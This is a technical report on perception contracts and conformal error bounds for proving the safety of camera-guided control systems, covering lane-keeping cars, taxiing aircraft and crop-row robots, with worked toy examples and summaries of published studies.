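# Perception contracts and conformal error bounds for learned safety detectors

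## How a learned detector enters a safety proof, and two ways to bound its error

Many machines now act on what a neural network computes from camera images. A lane-keeping system estimates how far the car has drifted from the centre of its lane and steers it back, and an aircraft can similarly follow the centre line of a taxiway. Control engineers have had methods for decades for proving that a controller keeps a machine out of danger. Such a proof covers every situation in its mathematical model, while test drives can cover only some of them. But these methods assume that the controller receives the true position and speed, or readings with a known margin of error, and a neural network's estimates come with no such margin.

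A safety proof for one of these machines therefore needs an extra premise about how large the network's errors can be, or how often they occur. If that premise is false, the proof does not show that the real machine is safe.

### Why the camera stays out of the proof

Putting the camera and the network into the proof exactly as they are raises two problems. The first is the network's size. A network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, but Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, report that most realistic networks are too large to verify formally. The second problem is that even a tool that could handle a network of any size would need to know which images to check, for instance all the images the camera could take with the car 30 centimetres left of centre. Nobody can specify that set, because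 it depends on the light, the wetness of the road and other conditions that no one has fully listed, and the effect of each on the pixels is unknown. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, conclude that there is no sense in trying to prove anything mathematical about the map from states to images. They add that a "lane" is hard to specify in pixel intensities, although the requirement that a car stay inside one is clear.

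Existing tools can prove some properties of a network in isolation, typically that its output stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly. These proofs do not relate the image to the true state, which is what safety requirements concern.

A rival line of work replaces the camera with a second network that generates images from states, and then verifies the whole artificial system. Verification methods for these systems are improving fast. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided the entire state space of an emergency-braking benchmark, where the best earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. On the colour-image version, which had no earlier results, they decided over 80%. They also state that the guarantee carries over to the real machine only as far as the generated images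 are faithful to real ones. A safety proof for the real machine therefore still needs a bound on the error of a learned component, in this case the image generator.

### The closed loop and its vocabulary

Here x is the machine's true state (position, speed, heading), and w is the conditions around it, such as lighting and weather. Each cycle of the loop has four steps.

| Part | Rule | What a proof can use |
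|---|---|---|
| Sensor | observation o = s(x, w) | No formula for s, no full list of the conditions w |
| Network | estimate x̂ = h(o) | Known code, usually too large to analyse |
| Controller | action u = g(x̂) | A known program |
| Dynamics | next state x′ = f(x, u) | A known physical model |

The closed loop is x′ = f(x, g(h(s(x, w)))). The state produces an observation, the network turns the observation into an estimate, the controller turns the estimate into an action, and the action produces the next state. An error at one step changes the state from which the camera takes its next image.

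A safety proof can avoid modeling the camera and network by treating s and h as a single map from true states to estimates. In the simplest version, the estimate is x̂ = x + e, where e is the combined error of the camera and network. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, and point out that reasoning about safety then requires only a bound on e. This removes images from the problem, which is legitimate as long as the bound holds for the real camera in real conditions.

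The controller often needs less than a full state estimate. A safety predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the true state, such as "an obstacle lies within stopping distance", that a safety requirement depends on. A predicate detector is a learned function that takes an observation and outputs yes or no for that statement. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an emergency-braking system whose perception output is a single bit. Other detectors work on the latent state of a world model, a network that compresses observations into a vector, called the latent state, and predicts how that vector will change.

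A hazard is a state or action that is actually unsafe. A miss occurs when the detector passes a hazard as safe, and a false alarm occurs when it flags a safe case as a hazard. Both errors occurred in a pouring task described in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025). A camera-only world model gave low failure probabilities to many pours that ended in a spill. With a threshold strict enough to catch most spills, the resulting filter allowed pouring from an empty bottle, which cannot spill, only 18% of the time. A model with additional sensor inputs allowed it 60% of the time.

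Some of these errors cannot be fixed by changing the threshold. The predicate depends on the true state, but the detector receives only an observation or a latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) observe in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a safe state and an unsafe state can share one latent state. Any detector that uses only the latent state then classifies both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

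Proofs about the loop usually establish one of two things. One is an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside it. If the system starts inside an invariant that contains no unsafe state, it always stays safe. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to check a single step and show that from every state in the set, under every error the premise allows, the next state is also in the set. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start with a slightly weaker condition, a set of safe states in each of which at least one available action leads back into the set. The controller chooses its action based on the estimate, so a perception error can make it choose an action that leads out of the set.

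The alternative is to compute the system's reachable sets forward in time. A reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time under stated error bounds. Starting from all permitted initial states, an algorithm computes one set for each step up to some horizon and checks that none contains an unsafe state. The computed sets normally include extra states because exact sets are too hard to compute, so the check can reject a safe system but never accepts an unsafe one.

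### A toy loop

A one-dimensional car is enough to show most of what follows. Let y be its lateral offset, in units that put the lane edges at −1 and 1, so the car is safe when |y| is at most 1. The network outputs y + e. The controller removes half of the estimated offset, so the next offset is

y′ = y − 0.5(y + e) = 0.5y − 0.5e.

Hsieh and colleagues study a lane-keeping system that is a fuller version of this one. Its state also includes the heading, its steering law caps the steering angle, and its estimate comes from LaneNet, a lane-detection network that reads 512-by-256-pixel images.

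With perfect perception, e is 0 and the offset halves at every step, so the lane is an invariant. Suppose the network instead detects the neighbouring lane, whose centre lies at 2. A car at 0.8 is 1.2 to the left of that centre, so the estimate is −1.2 and the error is −2. The controller steers towards the wrong centre, and the next offset is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is outside the lane. A smaller error can be harmless. If a centred car receives an estimate that is wrong by 0.9, it moves to −0.45, then returns towards the centre if later estimates are good.

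Reachable sets are just as easy to compute here. If |e| never exceeds b, a largest possible offset of r becomes 0.5r + 0.5b after one step. With b = 0.2 and initial offsets of up to 0.6, the largest possible offset is 0.4 after one step, then 0.3, then 0.25, and it approaches 0.2.

### From an error in the state to an error in the label

The proof may need a guarantee about a label when the available bound is on the state estimate. Suppose the designer wants an alarm before the car reaches the edge, so any offset above 0.8 counts as a hazard, and the estimate is always within b of the true offset. (The other edge needs a mirror-image alarm.) An alarm that fires when the estimate exceeds 0.8 will miss some hazards. For example, if the true offset is y = 0.85 and the error is e = −0.1, the estimate is 0.75 and the alarm does not fire.

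Firing the alarm early, whenever the estimate exceeds 0.8 − b, prevents all misses as long as the bound holds. If y is above 0.8, the estimate is at least y − b, which is above 0.8 − b, so the alarm fires.

The drawback is false alarms. The estimate can exceed the true offset by as much as b, so the alarm can fire when the true offset is anywhere between 0.8 − 2b and 0.8, where the car is still fine. With b = 0.1, the alarm fires at an estimate of 0.7, and false alarms can begin just above a true offset of 0.6. With b = 0.4, the alarm still never misses, but false alarms can begin just off the centre of the lane, which makes it close to useless.

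The same shift works for the obstacle predicate. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the estimated distance is off by at most 3 metres, a car that brakes whenever the estimate is 43 metres or less will brake for every obstacle within 40 metres, though it may also brake needlessly for obstacles up to 46 metres away.

One bound on the state can serve many predicates in this way, but accuracy on one predicate does not give a bound on the state. A detector that is nearly always right about "y exceeds 0.8" may rely on very inaccurate estimates of y elsewhere in the lane, where the label is easy to get right. This is a reason to calibrate the detector directly when the controller needs only a single label.

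### Tolerated error and measured error

So far we have taken b as given. One way to choose it is to find how large e can be before some offset inside the lane leads to an offset outside it. This limit depends only on the dynamics and the controller, so it can be found without any images. Hsieh and colleagues reason in this direction, from the system-level requirement back to the permitted estimates. The result is a requirement on the network, and we must still check whether the network meets it.

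The other way is to run the network on images with known true states, record its errors, and compute a bound from them. This gives evidence about the network but not about safety, because a measured bound of 0.3 can be well within what one controller tolerates and too large for another.

A complete safety argument needs two parts, which Mitra and colleagues call conformance (the real network's estimates stay inside the permitted set) and correctness (every permitted estimate keeps the system safe). Both are necessary because the measured error has to fit within the tolerated error. The approaches differ in which part they prove and which they support with data. In all of them, the claim about the real network ultimately rests on data, so it matters what a finite sample of errors can establish.

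### Split conformal prediction

Taking the largest error in a test set as the bound is tempting, but the next image may well produce a larger one. Conformal prediction turns a list of observed errors into a bound for a new case with a chosen probability. The version in common use, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for training apart from the data for computing the bound. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe, which for a state estimate comes to this:

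1. Fix the network. Collect a calibration set of n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number that measures how wrong the network was on it. In the toy loop the natural score is the absolute error |e|.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability a. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let b be the k-th smallest, where k = ceil((n+1)(1−a)) and "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, set b to infinity.

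The coverage of the bound b is the probability that a new case's score is at most b. The theorem is that this coverage is at least 1 − a.

The proof uses the new score's rank when it is sorted together with the n calibration scores. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1).

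Because b is the k-th smallest calibration score, the new score exceeds b exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below it, which means its rank is above k. The new score is therefore within the bound exactly when its rank is at most k, which happens with probability k/(n+1). Since k is at least (n+1)(1−a), this probability is at least 1 − a. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − a by at most 1/(n+1).

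If n = 99 and a = 0.05, then (n+1)(1−a) = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration errors. Four of the errors are larger than the bound, and the coverage is 95/100.

The "+1" matters for small samples. With 20 scores, the conformal rule for a 95% bound takes the 20th smallest, and a new score falls at or below it with probability 20/21, about 95.2%. Without the "+1", the rule would take the 19th, since 19 is 95% of 20, and the probability would be only 19/21, about 90.5%.

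With too few cases, no finite bound exists. For n = 18 and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The new case has the largest error of the 19 with probability 1/19, about 5.3%, so using the largest observed error as the bound would exceed the 5% limit. At n = 19 that probability is exactly 5%, so the largest score works as the bound. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition, which in this report's notation is n ≥ (1−a)/a. A failure probability of 1% requires at least 99 cases, 0.1% requires 999, and one in a million requires 999,999.

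### What the theorem assumes

Exchangeability is the only assumption about the data. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. The distribution can have any shape, and the network can be arbitrarily inaccurate, though large errors produce a large b. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the coverage guarantee holds even when the scores are pure noise, but the resulting sets are useless.

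Keeping the calibration data separate from the training data makes the assumption plausible. A network tends to do better on cases it was trained on than on new ones, so a new error would tend to rank high among training errors, and the counting argument would fail. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable with one another once the training data are fixed. A frame picked at random from the same shuffled pool as the calibration frames meets this condition. It is much less clear whether the condition holds for a frame from next winter's driving, or for one that the car reached by acting on its own estimates.

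When the condition holds, the measured bound can be used in the earlier argument. Suppose the 95th smallest of the 99 errors in the toy loop is 0.1. An alarm that fires at 0.7 can then miss a hazard only if the new error exceeds 0.1, so the chance that a new case is a hazard that the alarm misses is at most 5%.

Lindemann and colleagues take a similar step for a robot that must come within 0.6 of two locations, known only through noisy sensors, with probability at least 95%. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and calibration gives a 95% bound C on it. The planner then has to bring the robot within 0.6 − C of each sensed location, so when each true location is within C of the sensed one, the robot ends up within 0.6 of both true locations. They also tested the bound by repeating the calibration 500 times at each of three sample sizes. With 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration cases,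 the error in a new case was at most C in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the repetitions, about what a 95% guarantee should produce.

### Four approaches and three questions

Four approaches use these ideas. Perception contracts start from the tolerated error and assign each true state a set of permitted estimates. A second group, which includes the work of Geng and colleagues, uses a measured conformal bound to compute reachable sets. The third, probabilistic model checking, uses error rates instead of error sizes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the probability of each estimate in each true state from a taxiing network's results on 11,108 test samples. Cleaveland and colleagues put intervals around such rates because a finite sample leaves them uncertain. The fourth approach skips the state estimate and calibrates the safety detector's threshold using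 only examples of hazards.

All four can end in a guarantee of the form "safe with probability at least 95%", but its meaning varies. The probability may apply to one image, one whole run, or an average over many possible calibration sets. The calibration data may stop being representative once the network's errors influence which states the machine visits. If the environment changes after engineers compute the bound, it is an open question how much of the guarantee still holds.

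## Contracts derived from the errors a controller can tolerate

In the toy loop, the error the car can tolerate depends on where it is. The next offset is 0.5y − 0.5e and the lane edges are at −1 and 1, so the car stays in its lane exactly when 0.5y − 0.5e is between −1 and 1. Doubling and rearranging shows that e must lie between y − 2 and y + 2.

At the centre of the lane, that allows an error of 2 in either direction. At the right-hand edge (y = 1), it allows any error from −1 to 3. An error of −1 there gives an estimate of 0, so the controller does not steer and the car stays on the edge. A more negative error makes the controller steer outwards. A positive error makes it steer back too hard, which does no harm unless the car overshoots the far edge. A bound that treats both directions alike must use the nearer limit, 2 − |y|, which is 2 at the centre and 1 at either edge.

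Whether the controller can tolerate the neighbouring-lane mistake now depends on the car's position in its lane. At an offset of 0.8 the tolerated errors run from −1.2 to 2.8, so an error of −2 takes the car out of its lane. The same error moves a centred car exactly to the edge, which still counts as inside.

A single error bound for the whole lane would have to be 1, the largest error the controller can tolerate at the lane's edge. A network with errors of up to 1.5 within 0.4 of the centre and up to 0.8 elsewhere would fail that bound, even though it can never steer the car out of the lane.

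### The case for starting from the safety requirement

The tolerance calculation uses only the controller and the dynamics, so existing verification tools can check it. Engineers can also do the calculation before anyone trains the network, and the result still holds after retraining.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derived such a contract for an aircraft that follows a taxiway's centre line. The aircraft had to stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. They divided positions and headings into bands and let the perception output be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm then worked backwards from the unsafe states to the weakest assumption, the loosest condition on the estimates that still guarantees safety. For a coarse model of the controller and aircraft, with 99 states,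 the assumption had 7 states when expressed in terms of the estimates alone. For the finest model, with 92,709 states, it had 301 and took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop.

They also extracted requirements that mention the true state. One covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees further right. The controller should turn left, and it does so if the estimate is correct, if only the position is wrong and puts the aircraft in the central band, or if only the heading is wrong and has the aircraft pointing straight ahead. The requirement allows these estimates. It excludes an estimate with both errors, because the controller would then go straight on. An ordinary accuracy score would count all three wrong estimates as errors, although only one of them is dangerous. The project's industrial partner uses such requirements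 to help decide what to demand of a network.

A specification derived this way is strict only in states where the controller can tolerate little error. A uniform error bound is the special case in which every state gets the same tolerance. Mitra and colleagues report that uniform bounds work when the environment is fairly constant but become too restrictive as conditions vary more.

The derived specification should also be readable, since it relates an estimated position to a true one and engineers understand both quantities. How readable it is in practice depends on how one builds it, and the evidence for readability is mixed.

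### Two conditions and a proof

Let I be a set of safe states, and let W be the range of conditions (lighting, weather, road type) that the safety claim covers. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions, here in the notation of the closed loop:

- **Conformance.** For every state x in I and every condition w in W, the network's estimate h(s(x, w)) is in M(x).
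- **Correctness.** For every state x in I and every estimate x̂ in M(x), the next state f(x, g(x̂)) is in I.

Together they ensure that if the system starts in I and the conditions stay within W, it never leaves I and so never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The first state is in I by assumption. Suppose the state x at some step is in I. By conformance, the estimate at that step is in M(x). By correctness, the controller's response to any estimate in M(x) leads to a state in I, so the next state is in I.

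For the toy loop, I is the lane and M(y) is the interval from 2y − 2 to 2y + 2, which is the true offset plus the tolerated error. The calculation at the start of this section proves correctness but does not establish conformance, which depends on the network.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. If M(x) contains every conceivable estimate, every network conforms, but some of those estimates will cause the controller to take the system out of I. If M(x) contains only the true value, the system stays in I because the controller is safe under perfect perception, but no real network conforms. It is hard to find sets that are large enough to contain the network's estimates but small enough that the controller keeps the system in I for every estimate they contain.

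The proof also relies on the model f of the dynamics. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume in their version of the theorem that the model can reproduce everything the real environment does. One way to satisfy this assumption is to give the model several possible next states, for instance to allow for some skidding.

### Where the idea came from

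The method dates from November 2021, when Hsieh and colleagues released a preprint that derived the permitted estimates from a safety requirement. They called the result an abstraction of the perception system. Two years later, Astorga and colleagues gave the general definition under the name "perception contract".

Contracts for neural networks are slightly older. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed them for vehicles, but built them from the network's behaviour rather than the controller's tolerance. They grouped training inputs into clusters and used a verifier to prove that every input close enough to a cluster's centre received the same label. On a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks take five numbers as input, they proved 177 such regions safe, 52 of them only against particular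 wrong labels. This leaves a gap for camera images, because nobody knows whether pictures taken on a real road fall inside the proven regions.

Most people now use the term "perception contracts" to mean the later work. In Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, the MIT roboticist Luca Carlone credits the Illinois group around Sayan Mitra with introducing the idea. The article also reports that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the group's guarantees on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier.

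### Building a contract with regression and a solver

The tolerance in the toy loop takes two lines of algebra. A real steering law has trigonometric functions and a cap on the steering angle, and a real network has biases that differ from place to place. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, deal with both by computing the contract piece by piece. They assume that the controller is safe when perception is perfect, and then proceed as follows:

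1. Partition the states in the invariant into cells, for example by a grid over lateral offset and heading.
2. In each cell, run the network on images with known true values, and use linear regression to predict its estimate from the true value. The fitted line (an affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant) gives the centre of the permitted set, so a consistent bias in the network moves the centre.
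3. Find the largest safe radius around that centre. An optimisation solver searches over all states in the cell and all estimates that would lead out of the invariant, and returns the smallest distance between such an estimate and the centre. The radius is set just below this distance. If no estimate could lead out of the invariant, the radius is infinite.
4. Insert the resulting contract into the C code of the controller and the vehicle model, and check the whole program with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs.

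The solver's answer is approximate, so step 3 subtracts the solver's bound on its error from the radius before using it. Step 4 is still needed because the radius guarantees correctness only for the mathematical formulas used in the optimisation, and the code can differ from them. For instance, the steering formula divides by the speed inside an arctangent, so the C program has to use a different library function to avoid dividing by zero.

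In the toy loop, using one radius for a whole cell excludes some safe estimates. Suppose the network's estimates are 0.2 too low on average in the cell from y = 0.5 to y = 1. The fitted centre is then y − 0.2, and the lowest safe estimate, 2y − 2, is 1.8 − y below it. This distance is smallest at y = 1, so the radius for the whole cell must be just under 0.8. At y = 0.5, the contract therefore permits only estimates between −0.5 and 1.1, although everything between −1 and 3 would be safe. A narrower cell excludes fewer safe estimates because its radius can be larger, almost 1.2 for the cell from 0.5 to 0.6.

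Correctness holds by construction. To test conformance, Hsieh and colleagues collect fresh test images in each cell and measure the fraction for which the network's estimate falls inside the permitted set, which they call the empirical precision of the contract.

### The LaneNet study

Their main test was a simulated electric car that steered with LaneNet at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. The cells covered offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees either way, in grids of 8×5, 8×10 and 8×20. The training images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and each cell had at least 300 test images. Computing all the cells of a contract took 4.5 to 22.5 minutes.

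Precision rose as the cells became smaller, and with the finest grid, several cells had a precision above 90%. Smaller cells help for the reason shown in the toy example, and because a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a short range. Precision was also higher in tests limited to two-lane roads, where the estimates varied less.

They also replaced LaneNet with the coarsest contract, giving the controller at each step an estimate chosen at random from those the contract permits. Over 50 three-second runs, the car's average tracking error was close to its error with the real network. This suggests that the contract is a reasonable model of LaneNet's typical behaviour, but it is not evidence about rare errors, which matter most for safety.

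A precision measured on 300 images is itself uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, bounds the gap. With n test images, the true precision is at least

measured precision − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 300 and δ = 0.1 the correction is 0.062. A cell therefore has to score at least 96.2% before one can state with 90% confidence that its true precision is 90%.

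The confidence applies to each cell separately. Dividing δ by 160 makes it hold for all 160 cells of the finest grid at once, but increases the correction to 0.111. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when precision is near 100%. For a cell with no failures in 300 images, it gives a lower bound of 93.8% on the true precision, while an exact binomial calculation gives 99.2%.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the precision as the probability that the system is safe. They sampled their test images uniformly over each cell and over the simulated conditions, but a real car does not visit all positions equally often, or encounter two-lane and six-lane roads, or day and dawn, equally often. Unless we know how the test distribution relates to the real one, we cannot draw any conclusion about the safety of the whole system from a precision of 95% or any other value below 100%.

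### Why the contract failed at the centre of the lane

Oddly, the precision maps showed that the contract did worst near the lane's centre with the car pointing straight ahead, which is the safest state. Precision was zero in some of these cells.

This happened because the requirement was stricter than staying in the lane. Hsieh and colleagues required that the tracking error, a combination of offset and heading error, never grow from one step to the next. Stability proofs often use this condition because a car whose error never grows cannot drift out of its lane. In the toy loop, it means the next offset can be no larger than the current one, so the symmetric tolerance is |y| instead of 2 − |y|. The tolerance is still 1 at the edge of the lane, but it is 0 at the centre, so a perfectly centred car needs a perfect estimate, which no network provides. In the LaneNet study, the regression centre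 was sometimes already unsafe by this standard, which left no permitted estimates.

We therefore learn little about LaneNet from the failure. Hsieh and colleagues relaxed the requirement, asking only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, and the bad cells around the centre disappeared. Those in two corners of the map remained, and they represent dangerous states in which the car is far from the centre and pointing further outwards.

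A second study tested a robot that drives between rows of crops, with a different network, different dynamics and only 38 centimetres on either side before it hits the plants. Precision again improved with finer grids and was again poor along a band through the centre.

The quality of a contract therefore depends on the invariant it is derived from. An overly strict invariant leads to alarms about harmless errors, which deriving the specification from safety was supposed to prevent.

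### Contracts as learned formulas

A ball around a regression line can exclude many safe estimates. In the toy loop, when the car is at the right-hand edge, the true value is 1 and the safe estimates run from 0 to 4. The largest safe interval centred on the true value runs from 0 to 2, which covers only half of them. Astorga and colleagues replace the balls with logical formulas, learned from data, that relate true and estimated values.

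The procedure starts with pairs of true values and the network's estimates, and keeps the pairs that preserve the invariant as positive examples. Two programs, a learner and a verifier, then take turns. The learner builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on sums and differences of the values, that separates the positive examples from any negative ones. The verifier uses a solver to search for a pair that the tree accepts but that would lead out of the invariant. If it finds such a counterexample, the pair is added to the data as a negative example and the learner builds a new tree. The loop stops when the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

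For offsets y between 0 and 1 in the toy loop, suppose the first tree accepts every pair of y and its estimate ŷ with ŷ − y ≥ −1.5 and ŷ ≤ 2. The verifier can return y = 1 and ŷ = −0.5, which moves the car to 1.25, outside the lane. Given this pair as a negative example, the learner might raise the lower limit on ŷ − y to −1. The new formula is correct because no pair it accepts takes the car out of the lane.

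The lane-tracking experiment used the same kind of simulated car and 24,144 pairs, divided into 40 regions by offset and heading. This time the tracking error was allowed to grow as long as it stayed below a small threshold. In 30 regions every training estimate was harmless, meaning that it preserved this relaxed invariant. With speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 metres per second, the method found a contract for all 30, and for the other 10 it found contracts that included all the harmless estimates. The crop-row robot experiment used 7,733 pairs in 25 regions. Every estimate was harmless in 14 of them, and the method succeeded in all 25. In these results, the formulas could use the true and estimated values separately. When they could use only the differences between the two, the method succeeded in 4 of the 11 crop-row regions where some estimates were harmful.

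Astorga and colleagues also ran the 2022 method on the lane-tracking task at a constant speed. The right-hand column of the table is for formulas that use only the differences.

| | Balls, as in Hsieh and colleagues | Formulas, as in Astorga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Harmless training estimates included, in the 30 easier regions | 94.7% | 100% |
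| The same, in the 10 harder regions | 50.9% | 100% |

The formulas take far longer to compute but fit far better, especially in regions where some estimates are dangerous and the shape of the boundary matters.

The solver approximates trigonometric functions and has limited numerical precision, so it sometimes returns counterexamples that the tree already excludes. Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract when the solver returned only such counterexamples, and they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved those contracts correct.

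Readability also suffers. One of their published contracts covers a car 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing back towards it. One branch is easy to put into words. If the position and heading errors add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. The other branch combines two more conditions and has no natural reading. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a contract, though they consider it interpretable. The 2022 paper is more careful, stating that a firm claim of intelligibility would require user studies, which it does not include.

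### Monitoring the contract instead of the car

Astorga and colleagues tested the contracts on new data from 800 simulated lane-tracking runs of 20 seconds and 400 crop-row runs of 10 seconds. A contract classified a pair correctly if it accepted a pair that preserved the invariant or excluded one that did not. In the easier regions, under the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly classified at least 99.89% of the lane-tracking pairs and all of the crop-row pairs. In the harder regions, they correctly classified between 79.6% and 99.5% of the pairs.

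They also call this figure precision, but it measures something different from precision in the 2022 study. A dangerous estimate that the contract excludes counts as a success here, whereas in the earlier study it would count as a failure of the network to conform. In principle, a network that was always dangerously wrong could score 100%. The figure measures how well the contract separates harmless errors from dangerous ones, and a separate count would be needed to measure how often the network makes dangerous errors.

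A contract that separates safe estimates from unsafe ones well is useful for monitoring test drives. It permits an estimate only if acting on it would preserve the invariant in every state of the model with the same true offset and heading, whatever the values of the other variables, such as speed. Checking whether the car stays in its lane, or within the invariant, covers only what happened on that drive.

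In one of the recorded images, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the controller held its course instead of steering right. At low speed this did not violate the invariant, and a monitor that checked only the car's behaviour would have classified the drive as safe. At higher speed the same estimate would have violated the invariant. The contract excludes the estimate at either speed, so a slow, harmless drive can reveal an error that would be dangerous at higher speed.

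This advantage covers only variables in the model. In these experiments, the model allowed speed to vary by half a metre per second but did not include the wetness of the road, which Astorga and colleagues mention as another example. The check also needs the true position, which is available in a simulator or on an instrumented test track but not in ordinary driving. Versions that work without the true position, and contracts that adapt to changing conditions, came later.

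### Conformance is tested, never proved

The main objection is that the proof covers only the easier part of the problem, the controller and vehicle dynamics, which could be verified before perception contracts existed. The new danger comes from the network, whose safety is supported only by test results.

The objection is correct about the facts. Mitra and colleagues confirm that network verification tools cannot check whether a perception system conforms to its contract, because the contract refers to the true state behind an image. Păsăreanu and colleagues also call a formal check infeasible. The Nautilus article reports that Mitra's team "managed to prove the safety" of lane tracking, but adds that the proof holds only if the perception error stays within a specified range.

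This condition does fail in practice. Miao and colleagues used a learned contract to correct perception errors while a simulated car was driving, in 45 scenarios that had ended in a collision or a lane departure without correction. The correction made 33 of them safe. In the other 12, they found from the logs that the network had violated the contract. Their theorem guarantees safety in every scenario if conformance is perfect, but nobody had proved that it was. On held-out data, the true state was in the set that the contract allowed for the observed estimate 91.2% of the time.

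Testing alone would also take a lot of data to rule out rare errors. A cell with 300 test images and no failures could still have a true failure rate of nearly 0.8%, at 90% confidence. The simulated car in the 2022 study took ten steps per second, so at that rate it would get one nonconforming estimate about every 13 seconds spent in that cell. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about 2.3 million images without a failure.

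The contract is still useful despite this objection, because it changes what engineers have to test. Without it, the only direct evidence of safety is a long series of complete drives, all of which are out of date once the controller changes. The contract lets engineers test each labelled image against a definite pass mark, whichever controller was driving when the camera took it. If the controller changes, they can recompute the contract and check the same images against it. These tests also locate failures, so Hsieh and colleagues could point to the corner of the map where LaneNet was dangerous, which a crash rate would not have shown them.

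A single violation does not necessarily cause an accident either. The computed sets are usually smaller than the full set of safe estimates, so many estimates outside them are harmless. But the proof doesn't show which ones, because it requires conformance at every step.

It may also be possible to prove that a perception network conforms to its contract, at least in scenes that one can model. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, construct a map from states to images that is simple enough to bound, and use it to compute reachable sets for controllers that take images as input. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from Gaussian splats, three-dimensional scene models that software learns from photographs. Its algorithm bounds every image that a camera could take from a set of positions, in scenes with more than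 750,000 elements. Feeding such a set of images to a network verifier could in principle prove conformance within the modelled scene, provided the verifier can handle the network. Engineers would still have to test whether the scene model matches the real road, including in the rain and at dusk.

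## Contracts for varying environments and for use at run time

A perception contract has to hold in every condition that the safety claim covers. If the claim covers both noon and dusk, the network's estimates for the same position vary more, and the permitted set has to contain all of them. As the claim covers more conditions, the set eventually includes estimates that would make the controller steer out of the invariant. The lane-keeping and crop-row studies used a fixed range of conditions, so engineers could not tell from a failed proof which conditions to exclude.

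Mitra and colleagues point out that the contract also refers to the true state, so a machine cannot use it directly to raise an alarm during operation. Since 2023, Mitra's group at Illinois has published methods to address both limits.

### Narrowing the conditions until the proof succeeds

The environmental conditions under which engineers claim that a system is safe are its operating design domain. Experts traditionally write the domain by hand, early in development, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, compute it instead. Their algorithm, DaRePC, starts with a wide range of conditions and a set of initial states. The user also names a nominal environment, a condition in which the system works from at least one initial state. The algorithm then proceeds as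 follows:

1. Sample states and conditions from the current ranges and run the perception system on each. Regression gives the centre of the permitted set for every state. Quantile regression gives its radius, chosen so that a set fraction of the sampled estimates, say 91%, falls inside.
2. Put the contract in place of the perception system and compute the reachable sets from the initial states.
3. If the reachable sets stay within the safety requirement at all times, accept these initial states. If at some time the reachable set lies entirely outside the requirement, stop and report the initial states and conditions as a counterexample.
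4. If a reachable set lies partly outside, split the initial states in two, remove conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, and return to step 1. The nominal environment always stays in.

Once the algorithm has accepted all the initial states, the remaining conditions are the operating design domain.

The 2022 method of Hsieh and colleagues set the size of each ball from the controller's tolerance, whereas DaRePC sets it from data and uses reachable sets to check whether the controller can tolerate that size.

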